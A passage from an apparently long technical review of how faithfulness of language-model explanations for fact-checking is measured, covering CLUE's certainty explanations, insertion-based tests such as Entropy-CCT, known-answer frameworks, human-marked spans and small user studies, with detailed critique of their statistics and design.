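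Single tokens ranked first on comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 cases and token pairs in the other five, so span pairs never ranked first. Span pairs beat the random baseline every time, whereas Ray Choudhury and colleagues had found the opposite for their top-ranked spans in a different set-up. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to words that make a span readable but don't affect the prediction. When the number of tokens is fixed, each such word takes the place of one that might matter more.

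Span pairs did best on sufficiency, ranking first in seven cases, while single tokens ranked first in three. Sun and colleagues credit the coherence of the spans. That may be right, but the result also fits the objection about unnatural input, since words in intact phrases look more like ordinary text than the same number of scattered words. On FEVER, both kinds of pairs had trouble outperforming random selection.

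The paper is inconsistent about whether higher or lower sufficiency scores are better. The printed formula gives one point when the verdict stays the same, which makes higher scores better, but according to the captions of the detailed charts, lower is better. The appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes, which agrees with the captions. The formula is therefore probably inverted and the ranking correct, but the paper does not give enough information to be sure.

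Two other features of the tests limit what the comparison shows about CLUE. The scores count only changes of verdict, so a fall in the verdict's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no effect. The tests also flatten each pair into a list of tokens. If the method had linked "lowers" to "vitamin" and "D" to "not", the test would delete the same four words as for the correct links and give the same score. The tests therefore provide no evidence that the paired spans interact, although capturing interactions is the reason for using pairs.

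Sun and colleagues measured three more properties. For simulatability, they trained a second model to predict the first model's verdicts, with and without the highlights. Span pairs helped most in nine of the 12 cases, by up to 7.9 points of F1. For complexity, they computed the entropy of the importance scores, which is low when a few items stand out. Single tokens and span pairs were about equally simple, and token pairs were more complex. They also measured agreement with human annotations. Span pairs matched the annotated links between phrases better than token pairs did, while single tokens often agreed with the annotated words less than randomly chosen tokens did.

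The CLUE paper (Sun et al.) cites this comparison as evidence that span interactions are faithful to the model and plausible to people. Plausibility has better support than faithfulness. The faithfulness results are mixed, come from small models of an older design, and concern only verdicts.

### From inserted words to correlations

Written explanations need another approach, because their sentences are not part of the input and so cannot be deleted from it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu et al., 2023) introduced a widely used test that inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the prediction changes and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

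They chose the words either at random or with an editor, a second model trained to find insertions that change the prediction. For up to 46.38% of inputs, the editor found an insertion that changed the prediction but did not appear in the explanation. Including the random insertions raised the maximum to 59.04%. When a random word did change the prediction, explanations omitted it more often than they did the editor's words, perhaps because random words are rarer in the dataset.

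*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) identifies two flaws in this test. A model can get a perfect score by copying the whole input into its explanation, which doesn't show which words mattered. The test also counts an insertion as influential only if it changes the prediction, so raising a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count, while raising it from 1% to 49% does not.

Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), measures how far an insertion shifts the label probabilities:

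$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y \mid X) - P(y \mid X')|$$

Here $X'$ is the input with the extra word, and TVD is the total variation distance. The test score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the new explanation mentions the word. In one example, Llama 2 had to decide whether the horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation mentioned the word. A faithful explainer should mention words like this more often than words with little effect, so mentioning everything no longer earns a high score.

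Llama-2 models had CCT scores between 0.036 and 0.411 on three tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model's explanations left out 24.1% of the words that changed its predictions on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and 29.3% on a version of SNLI with explanations. By the older test, the ECQA explanations are therefore more faithful. But their CCT score was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 on SNLI, because they repeated much of the question whether or not those words affected the prediction.

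A follow-up on 75 models by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found that correlation has a weakness too. They simplified the test by recording only whether the prediction changed. This simpler score explained 92% of the variance in CCT scores, and it has an exact formula:

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T - F)}{\sqrt{(kT + F)\,\big(k(1-T) + 1 - F\big)}}$$

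$T$ is the share of prediction-changing words that explanations mention, $F$ is the same share for the other inserted words, and $k$ is the ratio of prediction-changing words to the others. Suppose explanations mention 50% of the prediction-changing words and 10% of the others. If the two groups are equal in size, the score is 0.44. If only 1.4% of insertions change the prediction, as for one large Qwen model on a common-sense task, the score is 0.15. The model explains itself equally well in both cases, so the score drops only because the mix of inserted words differs.

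Few words influence the prediction, and mentioning those that don't lowers the score, so the score favours short explanations. The 2025 study therefore proposes requesting explanations of five lengths, plotting $T$ against $F$ for each, and measuring the area under the curve. Larger models within a family did better by this measure, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure in the study. All three tasks concern common sense, where the true reason for an answer is usually one that people would accept, so the trend may not hold where a model has an incentive to hide the true reason.

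All of these tests insert single adjectives and adverbs. They miss synonyms of the inserted word, and they give full credit to an explanation that mentions the word in a nonsensical sentence. The 2025 study notes that a model trained to score well might learn to fill its explanations with adjectives and adverbs.

### Entropy-CCT and CLUE's results

CLUE's explanations concern certainty, so the shift in label probabilities is the wrong quantity. In an earlier example, one span changed the verdict from "refutes" to "supports" while the entropy stayed at 0.666. The TVD is 0.68, which would make the span highly influential, yet it had no effect on certainty. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the TVD with the absolute change in entropy, $\Delta u = |u(X) - u(X')|$, and call the result Entropy-CCT:

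$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{m} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\neg m}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta u)}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_m\, n_{\neg m}}{(n_m + n_{\neg m})^2}}$$

The two means are the average entropy changes for inserted words that the explanation mentions ($m$) and omits ($\neg m$), and $n_m$ and $n_{\neg m}$ count these words. The score is a correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose explanations mention 5% of inserted words, which change the entropy by 0.12 on average, and omit the rest, which change it by 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.09, the score is $(0.04/0.09) \times \sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}$, or about 0.10.

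For each item, Sun and colleagues pick four nouns or verbs at random and try three random modifiers before each, which gives 12 altered inputs. They take the modifiers from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and do not filter out odd sentences, so an input might begin "Vitamin D jubilantly lowers your risk". Siegel and colleagues did filter their insertions, using a language model. In 2024 they kept the most natural 20%. In 2025 they found many of those still highly unnatural and kept only the top 5%. Because the CLUE test has no such filter, some of its entropy changes probably reflect the model's reaction to strange wording, so the objection about unnatural input applies here too.

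The results for 600 items per dataset were:

| Verifier and dataset | Baseline prompt | CLUE, spans in the prompt | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033* |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089* | 0.102* |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099* |
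| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043* | 0.098* |
| Average | −0.094 | +0.027 | +0.062 |

An asterisk marks a CLUE score with a reported p-value below 0.01. Supplying the spans raised the score in all six settings, and steering the model's attention towards them raised it further. Five of the six CLUE scores differ clearly from zero on DRUID, but only one does on HealthVer, so most of the improvement there consists of removing a negative correlation.

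Prompting without spans doesn't always produce that negative correlation. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen three HealthVer passages instead of two, the baseline rose from −0.028 to 0.08, while CLUE scored 0.10 without steering and 0.13 with it. Adding a passage improved the baseline by more than CLUE did, with or without steering. The comparison isn't exact, because CLUE used six span pairs with three passages and three pairs with two. With DeepSeek's reasoning model and two passages, the baseline scored 0.12, and CLUE scored 0.16 without steering and 0.18 with it. A plain prompt to that model scored higher than any CLUE result in the table. CLUE still scored higher than the baseline in both tests, but its advantage with steering was only 0.05 or 0.06, compared with an average of 0.16 in the main experiment.

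### Size, significance and direction

Sun and colleagues interpret each 0.01 of correlation as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that the explanation names a truly influential word, provided the groups are roughly balanced. If half of the inserted words are influential and explanations mention half of all inserted words, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a ten-point gap, with mention rates of 55% for influential words and 45% for the others. But the rate for influential words is only five points higher than it would be with no correlation.

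Explanations probably mention far fewer than half of the random modifiers. At a mention rate of 5%, with insertions again divided equally into influential and other words, the gap is

$$0.10 \times \frac{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}} = 0.044$$

or 4.4 points. Explanations would mention about 7.2% of influential words and 2.8% of the others. On the same assumptions, the average improvement from −0.094 to +0.062, which the paper gives as about 16 points, would be about 7.

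A small correlation can still be meaningful. In this example, explanations mention influential words two and a half times as often as other words, and the correlation could not exceed 0.23 even if they never mentioned an uninfluential word. The paper's results table gives correlations and p-values but not mention rates, so readers can't tell whether a small correlation reflects a similar difference in mention rates. Publishing the two rates next to each correlation would settle this.

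The p-values are calculated as if the 7,200 insertions per dataset were independent. But each item, a claim with its passages, receives 12 insertions, and the model may respond to them in similar ways. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the contributions to the score of two insertions into the same item, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about $1 + 11\rho$. With a $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, and the t statistic for Qwen with steering on HealthVer falls from 2.80 to 1.93. Its p-value, the only one on HealthVer below 0.01, would then rise to about 0.05.

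The DRUID scores with steering are more robust. Even if all 12 insertions into an item carried the same information, the p-values of these scores would be between 0.01 and 0.02. Siegel and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by bootstrapping over items. They draw whole items at random, with all their insertions, and recompute the score many times to see how much it varies.

Small subsets are also a problem. Sun and colleagues report an average score of 0.020 for HealthVer items with a wrongly labelled span pair, compared with 0.033 overall, and suggest that wrong labels reduce faithfulness. But the 21 wrong labels can affect at most 21 items, or 252 insertions, for which the standard error is about 0.06, so a difference of 0.013 is far too small to support the suggestion.

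**Differences between items.** Pooling all insertions can also produce a correlation unrelated to whether explanations mention the influential words. Suppose half of the items have a confident verdict. In those, every insertion changes the entropy by 0.02, and the explanation quotes the input at length, mentioning 20% of inserted words. In the other half, every insertion changes the entropy by 0.20, and the explanation mentions 10%. All words within an item have the same effect, so no explanation could pick out the influential ones. The pooled correlation is still −0.14, slightly lower than the worst baseline score in the table.

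This could partly explain why the baseline scores are negative. It also means that a prompt that changed how much the model quotes from confident and uncertain items could raise the score without making any explanation more faithful. Centering each item's 12 entropy changes and 12 mention flags on their respective averages before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

**Whether the supplied spans account for the correlation.** If "jubilantly" attracts enough attention to enter one of the three span pairs in CLUE's prompt, the model will probably mention it because it is listed there. Longer lists can't raise the correlation if the listed words are unrelated to the entropy. But unusual words may both attract attention and change the entropy, in which case a model that merely copied the list would still produce a positive correlation.

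To judge the method, it matters whether the written text adds anything to the list of supplied pairs, even if a reader might not mind where the right words come from. One could test this without generating any text, by checking whether each inserted word appears in the three supplied pairs and correlating that with the entropy change. Since the three main verifiers left out most of the supplied pairs, the list could even score higher than the text. Another useful control would supply randomly chosen pairs in the same prompt format. The baseline receives no pairs, so it can't separate the effect of having a list from the effect of having the right one.

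Entropy-CCT uses the absolute change in entropy, so it ignores whether the model became more or less certain. A rise from 0.77 to 0.96 and a fall from 0.77 to 0.58 both count as 0.19. If inserting "allegedly" makes the model less certain, an explanation that cites the word as a reason for greater certainty scores the same as one that correctly cites it as a reason for less. The score would not change even if every explanation stated the opposite of the true effect. This is a serious gap for CLUE, because its explanations state directions that nobody has measured.

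Testing whether explanations give the correct direction of a word's effect on certainty would require little more than the existing data. For each inserted word that an explanation mentions, a researcher could record whether the explanation describes it as raising or lowering certainty and compare this with the sign of $u(X') - u(X)$. If rises and falls are equally common, guessing would be right half of the time. At a 5% mention rate, the test could use only 360 of the 7,200 insertions, because the rest would not appear in an explanation.

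Even a signed test would use words that have little to do with evidence. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues change whole concepts in a question instead of single words. They estimate how much each concept affects the model's answer and compare that with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. For the vitamin D claim, one could set the two infection rates equal, recompute the entropy and see whether the explanation still cites a difference between them. This would test a reason a fact-checker might care about, but it would take more effort because each altered passage has to remain coherent.

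### Whether faithfulness metrics agree

The insertion tests compare two of the model's outputs, its explanation and its prediction. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency, since they don't show whether the same internal computation produced both outputs. They gave the CCT some credit, though, for using the model's probabilities. The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues weakens that distinction, because its simpler test reproduces most of the variation in CCT scores using only the output text. Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative compares how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction with how much it contributed to the explanation.

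This dispute matters in practice because different tests often rank explanations differently. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail metrics to written explanations of ECQA answers by four models. The metrics disagreed on 48% of items on average (range 36% to 54%), close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the explanation passed the first metric and failed the second, so the second was stricter.

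Metrics for highlights can agree much better. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how faithfulness metrics rank explanation methods for models that read documents with text and images. Five of the metrics correlated strongly with one another, including one that summarizes how much the prediction changes as more of the highlighted input is removed. Two others correlated with none of the rest and also failed to separate the explanation methods reliably. Some disagreement may therefore come from noisy metrics, which researchers could stop using.

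*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) used three scores to measure the effect of interventions on chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. For every intervention, the correlations between the scores were at least 0.67. All three scores measured the response to the same change, which makes agreement more likely but does not guarantee it. In the 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, the original insertion test explained only 9% of the variation in CCT scores, although both used the same inserted words and explanations. The original test ignores every word that leaves the prediction unchanged, and those words show whether an explanation is selective.

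In one chapter of Sun's thesis, she and her colleagues optimised models for one chain-of-thought faithfulness metric and then measured them on the others. Improving one metric that intervenes on the written reasoning did not consistently improve others of that type. Sun concludes that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should use several together. CLUE's positive Entropy-CCT scores therefore do not predict how its span pairs would do in a deletion test on entropy.

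*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewrites eight existing measures in a common mathematical form. It argues that "faithfulness" names a shared but not fully specified relation between a model and an explanation. Researchers may therefore disagree about the concept itself before they choose a formula. For example, when two passages report the same rates, highlighting only one of them fails the comprehensiveness test but passes the sufficiency test, and neither result is a measurement error. A researcher has to decide whether a faithful explanation must include every cause of the verdict or only enough to produce it.

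Agreement between metrics also can't show that they are right, since metrics that all delete words can all be misled by the unnatural text this produces. Checking the metrics requires cases built so that researchers know in advance which part of the input determines the output.

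## Comparisons with known answers and human-marked spans

Researchers can score a highlight by comparing the words a method picked with a reference set of words it should have picked. What the score measures depends on where the reference comes from. Researchers can design an experiment in which the model must use particular text, which then serves as a reference for faithfulness. Annotators can mark the words that justify a label, or a program can check whether a quotation implies the claim, but neither shows which words influenced the model.

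### When the source of an answer is known

Newport County is a football club based in Newport, Wales. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave language models a passage that puts its headquarters in Ankara. They kept only items where the passage contradicts the model's unaided answer. A model that answers "Ankara" must therefore have used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" relied on memory. The same logic gives four set-ups:

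| Set-up | Passages | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club is in Ankara | "Ankara" means passage, "Newport" means memory |
| Irrelevant | A wrestling company is in Santiago | "Santiago" means passage, "Newport" means memory |
| Double-Conflicting | The club is in Ankara; the club is in Calgary | "Ankara" means passage 1, "Calgary" means passage 2 |
| Mixed | The company is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | "Santiago" means passage 1, "Ankara" means passage 2 |

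Sun and her co-authors tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, and repeated the two-passage tests with the passages swapped. They compared four ways of scoring single words. One was deletion, with a padding token in place of each word, and another was integrated gradients with ten steps. A third used the attention weights of one last-layer head, chosen much as Ray Choudhury and colleagues choose theirs. The fourth was their own method, MechLight, which also displays the attention weights of a single head but searches all layers for it. It picks the head that does most to favour the model's answer $a$ over the competing answer $b$:

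$$S^{(\ell,h)} = \langle W_a, r^{(\ell,h)} \rangle - \langle W_b, r^{(\ell,h)} \rangle$$

Here $r^{(\ell,h)}$ is the vector that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the model's running state, and $W_a$ holds the output weights for the word $a$. Each product is the head's direct contribution to one word's logit. If a head adds 2.1 to the logit of "Ankara" and 0.3 to the logit of "Newport", its score is 1.8.

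The table gives results for one conflicting passage. The middle column shows how far the five highest scores reduce uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. The last column averages one divided by the rank of the answer word, so 0.33 corresponds roughly to third place. (The figures there are medians across models and datasets, except for attention, where the paper gives a mean.)

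| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Reciprocal rank of the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Deletion | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | 0.310 |
| Last-layer attention | About 9% | 0.147 |

None of these methods works well. Deletion was the best at distinguishing answers drawn from the passage from those drawn from the model's memory, but it still left about 80% of the uncertainty about the source, and its results varied widely between models and datasets. Integrated gradients often found the answer word but gave little indication of whether the model had used the passage. With two passages, MechLight was the strongest overall, removing 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used, compared with 17.9% for deletion.

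All the methods got worse with longer passages. With two long passages, deletion and integrated gradients favoured the later one, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove this bias. For each dataset, Sun and colleagues also inspected 50 failures in which the model had copied the answer from the passage but the top five words did not include it. In short passages, the top words were often punctuation, stop words or stock openers such as "Fact:". In long ones, they were often names or descriptions next to the answer. Sometimes the scores concentrated on the question itself.

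These results matter for CLUE because it takes its attention weights from one last-layer head and cites the same selection method. CLUE scores pairs of spans in larger models, so the poor result for single words may not fully apply to it. But MechLight's better result suggests that the problem is at least partly the method's choice of head. A bias towards the earlier passage would also be a problem for explanations that compare two passages. The evidence spans in the windmill explanation all came from Evidence 1, which fits such a bias, though this is only one example.

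MechLight had an advantage because it requires the competing answer and the other methods do not. This is not a problem for claim verification, where the competing labels are always known. A bigger difference is that the words "Ankara" and "Calgary" occur in the passages, whereas a verdict such as "supports" usually does not, so there is no copied word to show where the verdict came from.

The paper is unclear about whether deletion tests predict success against known answers. In one place it calls the failure of integrated gradients and attention surprising because both score well on faithfulness tests. Elsewhere it cites the same results to support a link between faithfulness and success in its own framework.

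### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

The framework leaves out passages that agree with the model's memory, where an explanation can most easily match human annotations without being faithful to the model. Suppose a verifier is given the claim "Newport County is based in Newport" and a passage that confirms it. Annotators would all mark "based in Newport" in the passage, and a method that highlights exactly those words would get a perfect agreement score. But if the verifier has memorized the answer and gives "supports" a probability of 0.95 with or without the passage, deleting the highlighted words changes nothing. The highlight then correctly identifies the evidence for the claim but not the reason for the model's certainty.

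High agreement with the annotators can also hide a verifier's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the verifier had instead relied on the club's name appearing in both texts. A faithful highlight would then mark the name, which the annotators did not, so a method would score lower the more accurately it exposed the shortcut.

### Links between phrases in SpanEx

Ray Choudhury and colleagues built SpanEx, a dataset of human-marked links between phrases, alongside their extraction algorithm. It has 7,071 items, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER. Three trained annotators worked on each item, linking a span in one text to a span in the other and labelling the link as a synonym, an antonym or a hypernym (a broader term, as "dinner" is for "French dinner"). They marked the largest meaningful phrases first, such as "two men" and "two women", then any smaller pair inside them, such as "men" and "women".

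The annotators saw the correct label before they started, and what they could mark depended on it. A contradiction needed at least one antonym, and no other label allowed one. If the evidence supported a claim, every word of the claim had to belong to a link. Ray Choudhury and colleagues sent back items that broke these rules. The marks therefore show how a reader can justify a given label, which is closer to what people find convincing than to what a model used. The earlier finding that Louvain span pairs match annotated phrase links better than token pairs do is therefore evidence of plausibility.

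The following are the shares of linked pairs that all three annotators marked, calculated from the paper's counts. A loose match requires only one shared token on each side.

| Dataset and span size | Exact match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, large spans | 24% | 65% |
| SNLI, small spans | 11% | 20% |
| FEVER, large spans | 33% | 68% |
| FEVER, small spans | 15% | 33% |

For small spans, two thirds or more of the pairs had at least one annotator who marked nothing comparable. Ray Choudhury and colleagues see this partly as a strength, since different annotators supply complementary reasons. But a method can therefore score poorly against one annotator and well against another.

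Annotators agreed much better on the type of link. For exact matches, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But these values cover only pairs that all three annotators had marked, and the rules had already narrowed their choice of type.

SpanEx can also be used to test whether models rely on the words people mark. Ray Choudhury and colleagues trained six BERT-type models, deleted the marked pairs of phrases and measured how much the verdict's probability fell per deleted token. They compared this with deleting random pairs, and pairs with one marked and one random phrase. For small spans, the links that should decide the label, such as antonyms for a contradiction, mattered more than random pairs in every case and more than half-random pairs in all but one. Links marked by all three annotators mattered more than disputed ones.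 For large spans from FEVER, the random and half-random pairs mostly mattered more than the marked ones, perhaps because long phrases contain many words that have little effect on the verdict.

Human marks can approximate influence, at least for small spans in short texts. The exceptions were two models that relied least on the relevant links in FEVER's "refutes" and "not enough information" items. They scored 68.9% and 46.8% on the annotated items, while the other four models scored above 81%. Human marks seem to describe a model best when it is working well, which is when people least need an explanation.

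### Quotations compared with annotators

Modern language models can quote the evidence when asked. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) tests how well these quotations match human choices, using 186 Czech and Slovak claims collected from comments under news articles, each paired with a relevant document. Two people from a pool of eight non-experts annotated each pair. They were told to highlight as little text as possible and to choose the part that "most convinces you", so the reference spans mark what a person finds convincing.

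The comparison removes stop words, matches each span in one set with at most one span in the other to maximize total overlap, and averages the F1 scores of the matched spans. The two annotators scored 48 out of 100 against each other. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 55 against one set of annotations, and Qwen3-14B scored 56. Baselines that picked random spans, or words shared with the claim or the search query, scored below 18, so the annotators were not just marking recurring words.

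These scores do not show that the models extract evidence better than people do. Every model agreed more with the annotations made in one annotation tool than with those made in the other, which suggests that the two sets differed in style. The matching method is also designed not to penalise a model for offering fewer spans than the annotator. The scores exclude invalid outputs, in which a model failed to copy the text word for word, as Mixtral did for 61.8% of the items. Jarolím and colleagues warn that these exclusions may remove the harder items and inflate some models' scores.

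Their test also involved no verdict for the quotation to explain, because the models were prompted to find text that supports the claim. The study shows that some models can find passages people would pick, which is useful for a reader who wants to check a claim quickly. The scores don't measure whether models can identify the spans that influenced them, which is the harder task in CLUE's baseline prompt.

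### Useful and irrelevant evidence

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, studied whole pieces of evidence rather than phrases. A piece could be a sentence, a table cell or a question with its answer. They mixed irrelevant pieces into four datasets in which annotators had identified the evidence needed for the verdict. They used one dataset both with and without the "not enough information" label, which gave five test sets. An explanation method had to separate the useful pieces from the irrelevant ones.

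They tested five verifiers but could run LIME and SHAP on only three: a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller model called GFCE with a built-in explainer, and Llama 3.1 70B. Both methods needed up to 500 runs of the verifier per claim, which was impractical for GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models, and Llama, listed the useful evidence themselves.

SHAP beat LIME in 62% of comparisons on accuracy and 69% on finding useful evidence. Both methods beat GFCE's built-in explainer in 13 of 15 comparisons, so GFCE's verifier reacted to useful evidence in ways its explainer missed. Claude's own lists scored highest overall. Finding useful pieces of evidence was harder than spotting irrelevant ones, and a baseline that only counted shared words was especially poor at it.

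In these comparisons, the reference is the evidence a verifier *should* use. Bussotti and colleagues assume that irrelevant evidence leaves the prediction largely unchanged and that useful evidence changes it, which holds only for a good verifier. On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, most of RoBERTa's prediction came from the part of the fitted model not attributed to any piece of evidence. A faithful explanation of such a verifier would give every piece a score near zero and do badly in the sorting task. Claude's lists may closely match the annotators' choices without having influenced its verdicts.

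The sorting also depends on a cut-off for the scores, which Bussotti and colleagues fitted on 100 training claims with known answers. A user explaining a verifier on new material may have no such claims. The leftover part of the prediction is still informative. On one test set, RoBERTa's "supports" verdicts typically depended little on any piece of evidence, so the model may answer "supports" whenever it finds nothing to refute the claim.

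### Whether the quotation implies the claim

A model can give a correct verdict but quote text that does not justify it, such as a passage with a different date from the claim. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured how often this happens. They used a separate language-inference model to judge whether the text quoted for each "supports" verdict implies the whole claim, and counted verdicts without a recoverable quotation as failures. The table gives accuracy, then the share of "supports" verdicts that passed, for models that gave a verdict and a quotation in one answer. 5PILS and DP use several retrieved documents per claim, while FEVER and SciFact mostly need one passage.

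| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5PILS | 71.8%, 50.2% | 76.4%, 34.9% | 74.8%, 44.8% |
| DP | 57.9%, 45.9% | 67.4%, 29.7% | 61.9%, 37.2% |
| FEVER | 88.2%, 68.7% | 81.7%, 47.8% | 88.7%, 49.7% |
| SciFact | 69.7%, 48.1% | 67.6%, 29.9% | 76.1%, 40.0% |

By this check, often fewer than half of the "supports" verdicts had an adequate quotation. Dey and Collomosse also built a method that finds a quotation for each part of the claim (who, what, when, where, why and how), then checks the evidence against the whole claim. For Llama on DP, this method raised the share of "supports" verdicts that passed from 29.7% to 68.1%, but accuracy fell from 67.4% to 53.8%.

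The low figures are only as reliable as the inference model. Dey and Collomosse tested it on FEVER and SciFact, where each item contained exactly one piece of evidence, the sentence that annotators had marked. In this test, a "supports" verdict is justified when the dataset's label is "supports". On their method's output, the inference model accepted 79% of justified verdicts and 5.6% of unjustified ones. Of the verdicts it accepted, 97.8% were justified.

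For the directly prompted models in the table, however, the check accepted only 58.5% of justified verdicts, even though all of them had a supporting sentence. Either the models quoted too little of that sentence or the check was too strict, and the paper doesn't establish which. A model that never gave an unjustified "supports" could therefore still score only about 59%. The true gap on these two datasets is probably smaller than the table suggests. 5PILS and DP have no marked sentences to compare with.

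This reference is a program's assessment of the logical relation between two texts, so it doesn't show what the model used or what people find convincing. A model could pass by reaching its verdict from memory and then finding a good quotation. A model that relied on a passage about the wrong event would fail, even if it quoted that passage faithfully.

### Averaging Bias and human references

Human references are unreliable even as a guide to what the evidence supports if annotators overlook errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found this kind of problem in labels for machine-written summaries. A summary is usually defined as faithful to its source only if every sentence is. If two of three sentences are supported, this rule gives the summary 0, while an average gives it 0.67. An annotator with a favourable overall impression may label the same summary faithful.

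Zhang and her co-authors had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the judgements using either an average or a strict rule and compared the results with the human label. The average correlated better with the human label than the strict rule did for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. They then looked at summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models objected to the same sentence. A manual review confirmed 50% to 89% of these objections, depending on the benchmark, but the samples contained only 10 to 28 sentences.

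This does little to undermine human-marked spans. The bias arises when people give one label to a whole text without checking its parts, and marking spans makes them check. SpanEx's rule that every word of a supported claim must belong to a link is close to the strict definition. None of Zhang and colleagues' experiments involved marking spans.

The labels behind the spans are more vulnerable to error. A smaller test found the same pattern within single sentences, which people had accepted despite an unsupported part. A claim with several facts could likewise get a "supports" label when the evidence backs only some of them, as HealthVer's guidelines allow. SpanEx's annotators saw the label first, so a wrong "supports" would have pushed them to find links for words that the evidence does not back up. A wrong label would also distort the test of the entailment check, which treats the dataset's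 label as the truth.

### References for certainty

All of these references concern a verdict or an answer, and most of them leave out the conflicts that a certainty explanation is supposed to reveal. Ray Choudhury and colleagues excluded FEVER claims with more than one evidence sentence, 16.8% of the items, because they would have needed links between the sentences. Jarolím and colleagues analysed only supporting evidence. Bussotti and colleagues dropped AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence, which covered 233 claims, because none of their verifiers predicts it. Dey and Collomosse check only "supports" verdicts. For the vitamin D claim, a quotation of the infection rates could pass their check even if the explanation never mentioned the 51-country comparison.

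Annotators could mark conflicts between passages to show whether the evidence gives a careful reader grounds for doubt. An explanation that omitted a marked conflict would be an incomplete account of the evidence. But the marks could not show that the conflict made the *model* less certain.

The known-answer approach could be extended to certainty by recording the entropy instead of the source of the answer. In the earlier invented example, the verifier's entropy is 0.666 when it is given only the infection rates and 0.885 when the 51-country finding is added. The added passage caused the rise, so a certainty explanation for the full input should include it as a reason for doubt. This would test direction as well as location, which Entropy-CCT does not. Because any extra text might raise the entropy, the test would need a control that adds an irrelevant passage of the same length, as in the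 Mixed set-up, to show how much of the rise comes from the conflict.

MechLight could be adapted in a similar way. The derivative of the entropy gives each label's logit a weight, $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$, so one could rank heads by the weighted sum of their contributions to the three logits. With probabilities of 0.73, 0.15 and 0.12, a head that adds 0.5 to "refutes" and nothing to the other labels would score about +0.085, where the plus sign means that the head makes the model less certain. This is untested, and it has the same weaknesses as MechLight: later layers can cancel a head's contribution, and the head's attention weights may not show where its information came from. But unlike CLUE's span extraction, it would select heads for their effect on certainty and show whether each one raises or lowers it.

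## Human tests of certainty explanations

Comparing an explanation with the model, or with words that annotators marked, doesn't show whether it helps anyone, so two studies tested CLUE's certainty explanations with people. In one, 12 people ranked explanations by quality. In the other, 208 people decided whether to rely on a model's verdict, some with a written explanation and some without. The ranking study is too small and noisy to establish a preference for CLUE. The decision experiment is much stronger, but it found no clear effect on decisions, and its design excluded one of the main ways a certainty explanation could help.

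### Ranking CLUE's explanations

Sun and colleagues recruited 12 native English speakers through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. They randomly picked 20 claims from HealthVer and 20 from DRUID. For each claim, Qwen2.5-14B explained its certainty in three ways: with the baseline prompt, with CLUE's span pairs in the prompt, and with the span pairs plus attention steering. Each participant ranked the three explanations for ten claims, giving 120 rankings on each criterion, or three per claim.

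Participants saw the claim, both passages, the verdict and the certainty score. The explanations had neutral names and appeared in a different random order each time. Participants ranked them on five criteria:

- **Helpfulness:** the explanation helps the reader evaluate the claim and the fact-check.
- **Coverage:** it includes the important points.
- **Non-redundancy:** it contains nothing repeated or irrelevant.
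- **Consistency:** it contains nothing "contradictory to the claim and the fact check".
- **Overall quality.**

None of these criteria measures whether the explanation accounts for the certainty score. The consistency criterion may lower the rating of a good certainty explanation. In the vitamin D case, the 51-country comparison contradicts the claim, so a participant who took the instructions literally would have to give a lower rating to an explanation that mentions it.

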